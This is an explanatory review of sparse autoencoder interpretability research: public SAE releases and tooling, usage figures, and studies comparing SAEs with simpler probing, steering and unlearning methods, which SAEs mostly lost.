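| Joseph Bloom, February 2024 | GPT-2 small | Weights for the residual stream at all 12 layers |
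| OpenAI, June 2024 | GPT-2 small | Weights and training code |
| Gemma Scope, July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Weights for three sites at every layer of the two smaller models, and three layers of the largest |
| EleutherAI, 2024 | Llama 3.2 1B | Weights for the MLP output at every layer, with about 131,000 latents each |
| Llama Scope, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Weights for every layer |
| Goodfire, late 2024 | Llama 3.3 70B | Access to latents at an intermediate layer through an online service |

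Goodfire, an interpretability company, focused on tools people could use. Its first preview, described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, was a chat window for Llama 3 8B that let people adjust SAE latents and see how the answers changed. The company then offered SAEs for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B through an API. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes that model as, to Goodfire's knowledge, the most capable openly available model with interpretability tools. A note on the same page says that Goodfire had retired the API and the demonstration by February 2026. Researchers who download weights avoid this risk because they can keep using the files whatever the publisher does.

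### What SAELens and Neuronpedia removed from the work

Someone training an SAE from scratch in early 2024 had to collect activations, write the training code and find settings that worked. Bloom described finding those settings as a bit of an art. A strong sparsity penalty left many latents dead, while a weak one produced latents that fired on a large share of tokens and seemed impossible to interpret. These dense latents improved the reconstruction, so the usual scores could look good even when the SAE was poor. A newcomer could spend weeks on such problems before starting to study the language model itself.

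SAELens, a software library for loading, analysing and training SAEs, grew out of Bloom's code for GPT-2. When Bloom released the GPT-2 SAEs, users had to clone a codebase that Bloom called "pretty crazy" and point it at a saved file. The SAELens documentation shows a single command that downloads the right weights and settings, given the name of a release and the position in the model. Researchers also don't have to convert each publisher's files to a common format, so they can more easily repeat an experiment on SAEs from several sources.

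Neuronpedia is a website that shows what each latent responds to. It started as a game in which players wrote over 10,000 explanations of neurons. In early 2024 its developer, Johnny Lin, dropped the game on Bloom's advice to focus on research tools. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, from March 2024, describes a page for each latent with the passages that activate it most strongly, an automatic explanation, and a box where users can type new text and see whether the latent activates. The team considered the box crucial because the strongest examples can be misleading. For example, a user who suspects that a latent for apologies really responds to any polite phrase can check in a few seconds.

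Neuronpedia requires "no setup and no GPU", according to its *Introduction*, so people who could not run a language model could still explore SAEs. For Gemma Scope, the website hosted a beginner's guide that let readers explore the latents of Gemma 2 2B. Lieberum and colleagues presented the guide as an introduction to interpretability in general.

The tools made SAEs easier to use without making conclusions drawn from them more reliable. Bloom suggested that newcomers look for latents whose Neuronpedia-style pages were misleading. In its announcement, the Neuronpedia team posed the question "what if SAEs suck?" and answered that it hoped the platform would help people find out quickly.

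### How much use did they get?

SAELens has the clearest usage figures over time. Ecosyste.ms, an open index of software packages, publishes each package's monthly downloads and the number of GitHub users who have starred (bookmarked) its project. The first row of the table comes from Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens* page, the second from a later Ecosyste.ms list, and the last from the GitHub page of Decode Research, which hosts the library.

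| Date of the count | Downloads in the previous month | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2024 | 2,577 | 53 |
| 20 April 2025 | 16,800 | 313 |
| 1 November 2025 | not given | about 1,000 |

SAELens downloads rose by a factor of 6.5 in under 11 months, but downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Some organisations keep complete copies of the Python package index, and according to PyPI Stats these mirrors download every new version soon after its release, so frequent releases raise the count. SAELens had gone through 132 versions by April 2025, or about ten a month. A rival library, dictionary-learning, had 253 stars at that time but only 194 monthly downloads and a single version. SAELens had about 1.2 times as many stars and 87 times as many downloads. Differences in how people installed the two libraries could explain some of this gap, but SAELens almost certainly did not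 have anywhere near 87 times as many users.

Stars are harder to inflate by accident, and they also rose about sixfold between the first two counts. The library gained about 25 stars a month until April 2025 and more than 100 a month from then until November, so interest kept growing after the disappointing results of early 2025. But stars reflect attention more than use, and people seldom remove them when they lose interest.

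Hugging Face does not track downloads of Bloom's SAEs, as the *GPT2 Small SAEs* page indicates, so it provides little evidence of their uptake. Even a high download count would have been ambiguous, since one person may download the same file many times, and Neuronpedia users need not download anything.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies found through Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology, a library of papers on language processing. They date one study to 2023, 18 to 2024, 53 to 2025 and 66 to 2026, up to their cutoff of 12 October. They warn against reading this as a growth curve, because their search concentrated on 2024 onwards and they date each paper by its latest published version, so a 2024 preprint can count towards 2025. OpenAI's June 2024 paper appears in their references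 under 2025 for this reason. The rise is large enough that it probably reflects real growth, but the yearly figures can't show when it began.

The same survey gives more direct evidence on the use of existing SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues labelled studies that use or compare existing dictionaries without building a new one as their main contribution. At least 64 of the 138 studies (46%) are in this group and use the dictionaries to describe what a model represents. In 55 studies, some of which are also among the 64, researchers used existing dictionaries to change a model's behaviour or build a system. Only eight studies proposed a new way to allocate sparsity, the subject of most of the labs' design work in 2024. The existing dictionaries were not necessarily public, but the studies that the survey describes in detail repeatedly use released SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

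### Did the releases cause the growth?

SAEs had begun to spread before Gemma Scope was released. By then, SAELens had more than 2,500 monthly downloads, Neuronpedia had been supporting SAE researchers for four months, and at least five sets of SAEs were available for GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues relied on the existing SAE community, and thanked Bloom, Lin and Curt Tigges for their help with the Neuronpedia demonstration and teaching materials.

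Gemma Scope could still have accelerated the growth. The stars and downloads are consistent with this, but a before-and-after comparison can't isolate its effect because other releases came at around the same time. Anthropic's results on Claude, OpenAI's paper, Google DeepMind's JumpReLU design and Gemma Scope all appeared between 21 May and 31 July 2024, and Llama Scope and Goodfire's services followed within months.

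Comparing models would give stronger evidence of whether releases increased uptake. Outsiders could not experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4, which had the most impressive SAEs of 2024, but this shows only that researchers need access to a model. Among open models, SAEs were often released for those that were already popular. Bloom chose GPT-2 small because so many people had studied it, so research on the model was partly a cause of the release as well as a result. Gemma 2 is a better test because the models were new in the summer of 2024 and interpretability researchers had no long history with them. Lieberum and colleagues said they hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability work, and it did become one of the standard choices. This would be hard to explain without Gemma Scope, since other open models of similar size were available.

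Researchers also trained their own SAEs when their questions required it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe work on Whisper, a speech recognition model, and on a multilingual search model, neither of which Gemma Scope covers. The studies they describe include no speech or image work from 2024, one such study from 2025 and 11 from 2026. This suggests that the lack of ready-made weights did not stop researchers with a strong reason to use SAEs, although by then they could use public code and published advice.

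Convenience and comparability probably mattered more to researchers who used Gemma Scope than saving computing power did. Much of their work used SAEs for single layers of the 2B model, which they could have trained themselves on a modest academic budget. If saving computing power had been the main reason, we would expect them to concentrate on the parts that took the most computing power to reproduce, such as the complete set for the 9B model, which they used but did not focus on. With common weights, two groups can examine the same latent, and researchers can compare a new method with SAEs that reviewers already know.

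#### Anthropic's prestige and vivid demonstrations

Anthropic's influence explains much of the early interest in SAEs. Nanda began by replicating its results, Bloom used its training advice, and Neuronpedia's pages for latents are based on the ones Anthropic published with its first paper. But Anthropic did not release weights for its Claude SAEs, and other groups supplied the weights and tools that people needed to work on SAEs.

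Golden Gate Claude gave the method a memorable public example in May 2024. agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, recalls that interpretability researchers were very excited about SAEs in 2023 and especially in 2024. Both Anthropic's papers and the demonstration could have contributed to that excitement. SAELens had only 53 stars on 1 June, eleven days after the Claude results, so the publicity had not yet brought many people to the tools, though it may have done so later. Neuronpedia and Goodfire let visitors steer a model themselves, which also made it hard to separate demonstrations from tools.

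#### Mentoring programmes

Mentoring is a more serious rival explanation because it produced both the tools and some of their users. Bloom made the GPT-2 SAEs in the winter 2023–24 cohort of ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced ones. The mentors were Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who both later co-wrote Gemma Scope. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, which came with another set of open weights, was also from this cohort. Bloom was still in MATS when Neuronpedia launched its tools for SAEs, and the launch post recommended the programme to people who wanted to learn.

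A small network of people trained newcomers, suggested projects to them and released the materials they needed. The newcomers might have worked on SAEs even if they had needed to train their own, as Bloom did. Mentoring is a less convincing explanation for later work in language processing, medicine and speech, because much of it came from groups that had no evident connection to MATS but could still use public weights.

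#### Metrics that were easy to improve

SAEs also suited researchers who wanted a measurable result, because they could compare a new design with an old one on sparsity and reconstruction. A better trade-off between the two could support a paper even if nobody knew whether the latents had become more useful. Released SAEs made these comparisons easier by providing a baseline. *SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, later ran the same tests on hundreds of open SAEs.

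Easy metrics probably explain only part of the growth. Lamsiyah and colleagues list dictionary design as the main topic of 28 of the 138 studies they cover, or about 20%. The share fell from 28% in 2024 to 23% in 2025 and 15% in 2026, although the 2024 figure rests on only five design papers. If easy metrics had been the main attraction, design papers should have made up more of the total. However, some of the other studies may also have had easy metrics, such as scores for automatic explanations.

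Released weights and tools made it easier to start working with SAEs, made Gemma 2 a standard model to study, and let researchers use SAEs in many studies without training any. The evidence supports a moderate claim that the releases increased uptake, since Anthropic's results and the mentoring network had already created the demand, and no available count shows how much smaller the field would have been without them.

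### The cost of convenience

Easy access concentrated research on a few small models, and sometimes on a single layer. In October 2026, more than two years after Gemma Scope appeared, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) still used activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer for which Gemma Scope offers its full range of dictionary sizes. The researchers trained their own SAEs on about 50 million tokens, one-eightieth of the number used for the smallest Gemma Scope SAEs, and also evaluated Gemma Scope's. With a different layer or model, they would have had fewer published SAEs to compare with.

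This habit makes results easier to compare, but dozens of papers can then share the same weakness. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained mostly on English text, and Lieberum and colleagues found that they did worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. Somebody who uses them to study other languages may mistake a gap in the SAE's training for a gap in the language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reduced this risk by using Llama 3.2 1B as its main model, with EleutherAI SAEs trained on multilingual text. It used Gemma 2 as a check in some experiments.

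The available weights can also limit what a comparison shows. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark for controlling which language Llama 3.1 8B answers in. Its creators had SAEs for only five layers, which may not have included the best layer for steering. A poor result could then reflect the layers tested as well as the method.

The standard public releases are the right choice for some studies. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether published descriptions of latents hold up across languages and rewordings. It uses public models, SAEs and labels in order to examine "the interpretability stack practitioners actually use". Most of the work is on Gemma 3 27B with the later Gemma Scope 2 suite, and the analysis is repeated on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a critical test of SAEs as classifiers, also used both Gemma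 Scope and Llama Scope. Using a second suite from a different team helps show whether a result depends on one set of weights.

Small models limit what researchers can study with released SAEs, and a second suite for models of similar size does not remove that limit. Lieberum and colleagues had hoped that outside researchers would use Gemma Scope to study chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and problems they associated with larger models, such as jailbreaks. A model with 2 billion parameters shows only simple versions of much of this behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* cites more complex behaviour as a reason for moving to newer models. The new suite has SAEs at every layer for models up to 27B parameters and focuses more on chat versions.

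## Did sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

Simpler methods usually beat sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in direct comparisons on classification, steering and the removal of dangerous knowledge, though researchers reported a few practical successes with SAEs in 2024. These comparisons need a downstream task, which people can state and score without mentioning interpretability, and a baseline, which is the simpler method they would otherwise use. Several early gains shrank or disappeared when researchers tried a better baseline.

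### Removing a misleading cue from a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to repair a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when predicting profession. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, it got the profession right only 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

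The repair method, called SHIFT, first estimates how much each latent affects the classifier's output. Switching off every latent in turn would be slow, so the researchers multiplied each latent's value by the slope of the output with respect to that latent. This identified 67 influential latents. They read the text that activated each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as those that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies. They set those 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still switched off.

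| Method | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Removing 55 neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in the third column. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on the group it handled worst, out of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. SHIFT with retraining almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no labels that separated gender from profession. It also beat the concept bottleneck probe, which classifies a text by its similarity to a set of chosen concepts. The neuron method did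 much worse, even though the researchers gave it an unfair advantage by using the balanced labels to choose which neurons to remove. They could not run SHIFT itself on neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

However, Marks and colleagues had left out a very simple baseline. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a LessWrong post, tested it by deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier on the rest. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. That was at layer 1 of the model, and accuracy was 86.5% at layer 4, the layer Marks and colleagues had used.

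The same post gives some evidence that SHIFT had been indirectly deleting gendered words. Switching off only the ten latents at the embedding, the model's initial encoding of each token, gave 85.6% accuracy, close to the 88.5% from switching off all 55. Switching off only the other latents gave 84% accuracy overall, but 58.5% for the worst group.

Samuel Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, agreed that word deletion matched SHIFT on this task. Marks also accepted that SHIFT might fail in the same cases as word deletion, and thought only tests on other tasks could settle this. SHIFT does have the advantage that it can expose a misleading cue nobody has noticed, whereas word deletion requires people to know about the cue first. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) turned SHIFT into a family of tests for SAEs,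 including one based on Amazon reviews. The word-deletion post described this follow-up work as promising but still fairly artificial. It called for attempts to separate concepts that matter for safety, such as doing what a person wants and doing what looks good to that person.

### Keeping regexes out of code

The other early success was on a problem that a company already had. The company was using a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to find bugs, and it did not want the tests to contain regular expressions (regexes), which are patterns for matching text. According to Marks, in *Sam Marks's Shortform*, the company had tried better prompts and had asked a second model to rewrite the answers, but neither worked. Karvonen and others then used SAE latents to detect when the model was writing a regex and steer it away.

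They compared this with detection and steering based on supervised directions learned from datasets they had assembled themselves. SAEs did better in this setting, where labelled data were scarce. Marks thought that, if the account was correct, this was the first known use of SAEs on a problem that arose in practice.

The case is stronger than most because the company had tried the obvious alternatives first. But it covers only one task, and the company did not put the solution into production. A regex is also easy to recognise from its characters, so an SAE is likely to have a latent for it, whereas deception or harmful intent may not correspond to any one latent.

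### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a harder concept, detecting requests with harmful intent. They expected ordinary linear probes to do well on familiar kinds of request, but thought SAEs might do better on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning requests that differed in kind from the training data. An ordinary probe is dense, so it can use every dimension of the activation, including any that separate the training examples by coincidence. A sparse probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on such coincidences.

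The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The team added jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals, to some of the harmful requests, and counted these as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked. They also made harmless requests that looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a harmful text contained. For the out-of-distribution (OOD) set, they used different source datasets and held back some types of jailbreak and harmless rewording, generally keeping the stronger jailbreaks to make the set harder. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples.

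The experiment probed layer 20 of the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B, where results were most reliable. The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set.

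A probe using only the best single latent could not fit even the training set. Probes with five or more latents came much closer to the dense probe, and those with about 20 fitted the training set and did well on new examples of the same kind. But they did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set, contrary to the team's prediction. Two ways of choosing the latents gave similar results.

The team suspected a problem with the SAEs, because Google DeepMind had trained its chat-model SAEs on ordinary text laid out as user prompts, without any replies written by a chat model. Fine-tuning the SAEs on real chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe, and training new SAEs from scratch on chat data was no better. Other changes to the fine-tuning also made little difference, though Smith and colleagues acknowledged that their test might have been too noisy to detect small improvements.

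#### What the reconstruction had lost

A sparse probe could fail because it uses too few latents or because the SAE has lost the relevant information. To separate these explanations, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's whole reconstruction of the activation. A linear probe with weights w computes

w · x̂ = w · b_dec + f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + fₘ(w · dₘ)

where fᵢ is the value of latent i and dᵢ is its decoder direction. The probe can therefore draw on every active latent. If it does worse than a probe on the original activation, the restriction to a few latents can't be the reason.

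The probe using SAE reconstructions did almost as well as the original probe on familiar data, scoring about 0.002 lower on the test set. On the out-of-distribution set, it scored 0.048 lower, which would put it at about 0.95. With the fine-tuned SAEs, the drop was 0.039. The reconstructions kept enough information to separate familiar requests but lost some of what helped the original probe recognise new ones. This is stronger evidence against these particular SAEs than the sparse-probe result, because it doesn't depend on how many latents the concept requires.

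#### How much the result shows

Smith and colleagues suggested several reasons the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would perform poorly. The SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some. They may also have had latents for misleading cues as well as genuine ones, so a sparse probe would not necessarily select the genuine ones.

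While inspecting SAE latents, the team discovered that only the harmless examples contained questions, and they removed this and other accidental differences before the main experiment. This put SAEs at a disadvantage in the comparison, because the dense probe probably benefited from the cleanup too. The dense probe's score was also near-perfect, which left SAEs almost no room to do better. The team would have found a tie encouraging, but SAEs would have had a better chance of winning on a task that was hard for ordinary probes.

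Smith and colleagues did not consider the experiment decisive on its own. It contributed to Google DeepMind's decision to cut back on SAE research, along with other groups' results on probing, steering and unlearning. Smith and colleagues also cited work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for harder tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They collected 113 classification datasets, ranging from easy tasks, such as deciding whether an athlete plays basketball, to difficult ones, such as telling which headlines had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote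 both this paper and the Google DeepMind study, so the two studies are not fully independent. But both researchers had also worked on Gemma Scope and had little reason to want SAEs to fail.

For each dataset, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on them. They compared this with five baseline methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

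#### Does an SAE probe add anything?

If researchers try many SAEs and report whichever does best on the test data, they can find an advantage by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a method they call the "quiver of arrows". They simulated a practitioner who tries several probing methods on validation data and uses the best one, and they recorded that method's score on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the set and repeated the process. The change in test score measures the benefit of having SAE probes available.

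With plenty of balanced data, the simulated user chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the test score because a method sometimes scores best on validation data by chance and then does worse on the test. The researchers had not expected SAEs to help much in these conditions, so they also tried four difficult conditions.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | How they compared the methods |
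|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | With and without SAE probes in the set |
| Unbalanced classes | From 5% to 95% positive examples | With and without SAE probes in the set |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |
| Shifted data | Test examples altered, for instance by translation | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |

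SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. On the eight datasets with shifted data, they often generalised worse than logistic regression. The study compared methods directly in the wrong-label and shifted-data conditions because the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so a user could not rely on it to choose a method.

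In one of the shifted tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". One latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The latent did not fire on the French phrase at all, and its published description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation. Removing latents that another language model judged irrelevant improved results on two of the three tasks the researchers examined. The gains were much smaller than the probes' losses on the shifted data, so misleading latents were not the main problem.

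#### Gains that disappeared

Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting misuse of biology. Their SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the final token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%.

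This comparison favored the SAE probes, which could now use the whole prompt while the baselines saw only one token. Anthropic's baseline had also used the whole prompt, by taking the highest value of each raw coordinate, but this works badly because the coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a probe that learns how much weight to give each token and averages over them accordingly. With this baseline included, and when both methods could use either the final token or the whole prompt, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

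SAEs also seemed useful for finding faults in datasets. A latent that responded to ungrammatical text exposed many mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset. The researchers later found that logistic regression flagged similar sentences. But on the mislabelled examples, the single latent was more accurate than the ordinary probe, which had learned from the faulty labels.

The labs' newer SAE designs from 2024 made progress on sparsity and reconstruction, but this did not clearly carry over to classification. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, from Anthropic's original to the Matryoshka SAEs of December 2024. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the differences were not statistically significant.

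The study used the layer where the baselines did best, which may not have been the best layer for SAEs. It also mentions work by Gallifant and colleagues in which a modified SAE probe outperformed baselines on safety-related datasets, though those baselines used only a single token. But the study covered a wide range of tasks, so one badly chosen task is unlikely to explain the overall result.

### Did the probing tests ask the right question?

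The most common objection was that these tests suited supervised methods. Anyone with clean labels for a known concept can train a probe on it directly, and a reader of Google DeepMind's post called a linear probe "in some sense the optimal tool for the job". The SAE learned its latents without any information about the task, and its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. The model's own concept might also differ slightly from harmful intent as people define it. A latent that captured the model's version faithfully would then score worse than a probe trained on the human version, even if the latent were more informative about the model.

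This objection explains why SAEs might lose on familiar data, as both teams had expected. It is less persuasive for the difficult conditions, where the researchers had hoped that a small set of meaningful latents would make up for the lost information. The results are good evidence against using SAEs as classifiers when labels are available, but the objection makes them weaker evidence that the latents misdescribe the model.

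Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise much better than dense ones. On this view, the experiments tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't specific to SAEs. A fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use, as in SHIFT. Marks also thought that strong results from simple baselines should lower expectations for interpretability as a whole.

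Nanda replied that harmful intent is a concept safety researchers care about, so a method that can't find it is less useful, whatever the reason. He would have accepted a small shortfall, but he thought the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues accepted part of Marks's point, acknowledging that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

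The disagreement is partly about which problems people will face. Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable when nobody can collect data that separate two explanations of a model's behaviour. For example, a model might give the answer it believes is correct, or the answer it thinks a human believes is correct. If the two always coincide in the available data, a probe cannot learn the difference from labelled examples. Another reader doubted that this would happen often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. The 113 datasets and the harmful-request test don't settle the disagreement, because labels were available in both.

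Goodfire also argued that published tests might underestimate SAEs, because they mostly used good labels and data that changed little between training and use. The company has a commercial interest in SAEs, and its criticism doesn't fit these two studies well. Both teams tested on data that differed from their training data, and Kantamneni and colleagues also deliberately corrupted labels.

### Steering and AxBench

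Supervised probes have no obvious advantage in steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods at both steering and detecting concepts. It used 500 concepts per layer, at two layers in each of the chat-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each one was supposed to have a matching latent.

For each concept, another language model wrote texts that expressed it. The researchers trained the supervised methods on these texts and some negative examples, using only 144 examples per concept. The detection test included difficult negatives, such as texts that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, each method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then scored every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept,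 how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three:

Score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer that scores 0 on any of the three gets 0 overall, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept fails, as does one that repeats the concept but ignores the instruction. An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
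|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and ReFT-r1, introduced by Wu and colleagues, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Prompting steered best and did not require access to the model's activations. SAEs averaged only 0.165. The smallest score above zero is 1, so at least 83% of their steered answers scored zero. The difference between averages, a simple steering vector, also failed on most answers, and it beat SAEs by much less than prompting beat either. SAEs did steer better than linear probes, which were among the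 best methods for detection.

The SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers used labelled examples instead of the descriptions to find the best latent. Many of the descriptions must therefore have been wrong or too narrow, and Wu and colleagues accepted that poor descriptions were at least partly responsible for the SAEs' results. The detection test was also fairly easy, since simply counting words scored 0.914, nearly matching the best latent without using anything from inside the model.

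#### Choosing better latents

Picking latents with labelled examples made them much better at detection but slightly worse at steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation. Some latents mainly respond to a concept in the text the model reads, while others mainly affect what it writes, and a latent can do one without the other.

Arad and colleagues scored each latent's input and output roles separately, using the tokens that its decoder direction most directly promotes in the model's output. A latent has a high input score if it fires on those tokens when they appear in a text, and a high output score if strengthening it changes the model's writing in the way those tokens suggest. Latents with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.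 People usually describe a latent by the text that activates it, so descriptions tend to lead them to the wrong latents for steering. They tested only residual-stream SAEs on Gemma 2 models and steered with one latent at a time.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a similar problem with choosing latents by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour. Across several tasks, the most correlated latents were not the best set for steering. Latents that pointed in a similar direction to a linear probe tended to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests including latents that share a concept between them. However, it finds those latents with a supervised probe, so the SAE does not remove the need for labelled data.

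Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, returned to AxBench with better descriptions of the latents. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it fired and looked for a tag that this share predicted well. They removed latents with very low output scores, kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs, and chose a separate steering strength for each pair.

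On several of the sites, SAE steering roughly matched AxBench's LoRA score but stayed below prompting. Output scores mattered only modestly, so most of the improvement seems to have come from better descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 randomly chosen latents, using the Neuronpedia description of each, and got results close to the original ones, which suggests that AxBench measured those latents correctly.

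But the new result is less favourable to SAEs than it first appears. Wu and colleagues tested each method on every concept in a list, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which they had found a good latent. These concepts also seem to have been easier, because prompting scored higher on them too. The LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts, so SAEs and LoRA were not tested on the same concepts. The experiment shows that some latents can steer well, but a user may not find one for a particular concept.

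Jørgensen and Hansen used Gemma Scope SAEs from 2024, so the improvement did not depend on newer dictionaries. They think steering with latents is less suitable for products because it does what they call "controlled damage" to the model. They find steering more useful for checking what a latent represents.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning means making a model lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to do this with SAEs in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They used 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions from a benchmark for hazardous knowledge. Gemma 2B, a first-generation Gemma model, answered 560 of them (44%) correctly. Because guessing alone would give about 25%, the researchers kept only the 172 questions that the model got right in all 24 possible orders of the four answers.

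The researchers began with one question about antibiotic resistance and a latent that responded to text about evolution and natural selection. Setting the latent to zero had almost no effect, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 99%. When they instead set the latent to about −20 wherever it would normally have fired, the model became equally confident in a wrong answer. The latent's highest normal value on these questions was about 11. The change worked for 19 of the 24 orders of the answer choices and did not affect the model's answers to unrelated questions.

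Since setting the latents to zero had no effect, setting them to a large negative value might have worked only by disrupting the model whenever biology came up. Farrell and colleagues tested this by intervening when the same latents were active, but pushing the model's activation in the directions of randomly chosen latents. On Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more harm to general text prediction, so the original directions mattered. On the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well, so the SAE may have been useful there mainly for detecting biology questions.

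The researchers then compared the approach with RMU, an existing method that fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on dangerous text and preserve them on other text. They used Gemma 2 2B and a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, and changed 10, 20 or 50 latents at once. When both methods reduced accuracy on the biology questions to similar levels, the SAE method did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but appeared to do less damage to the prediction of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the SAE method's side effects were similar to or larger than RMU's, and that SAEs or the way of intervening on them would have to improve a great deal.

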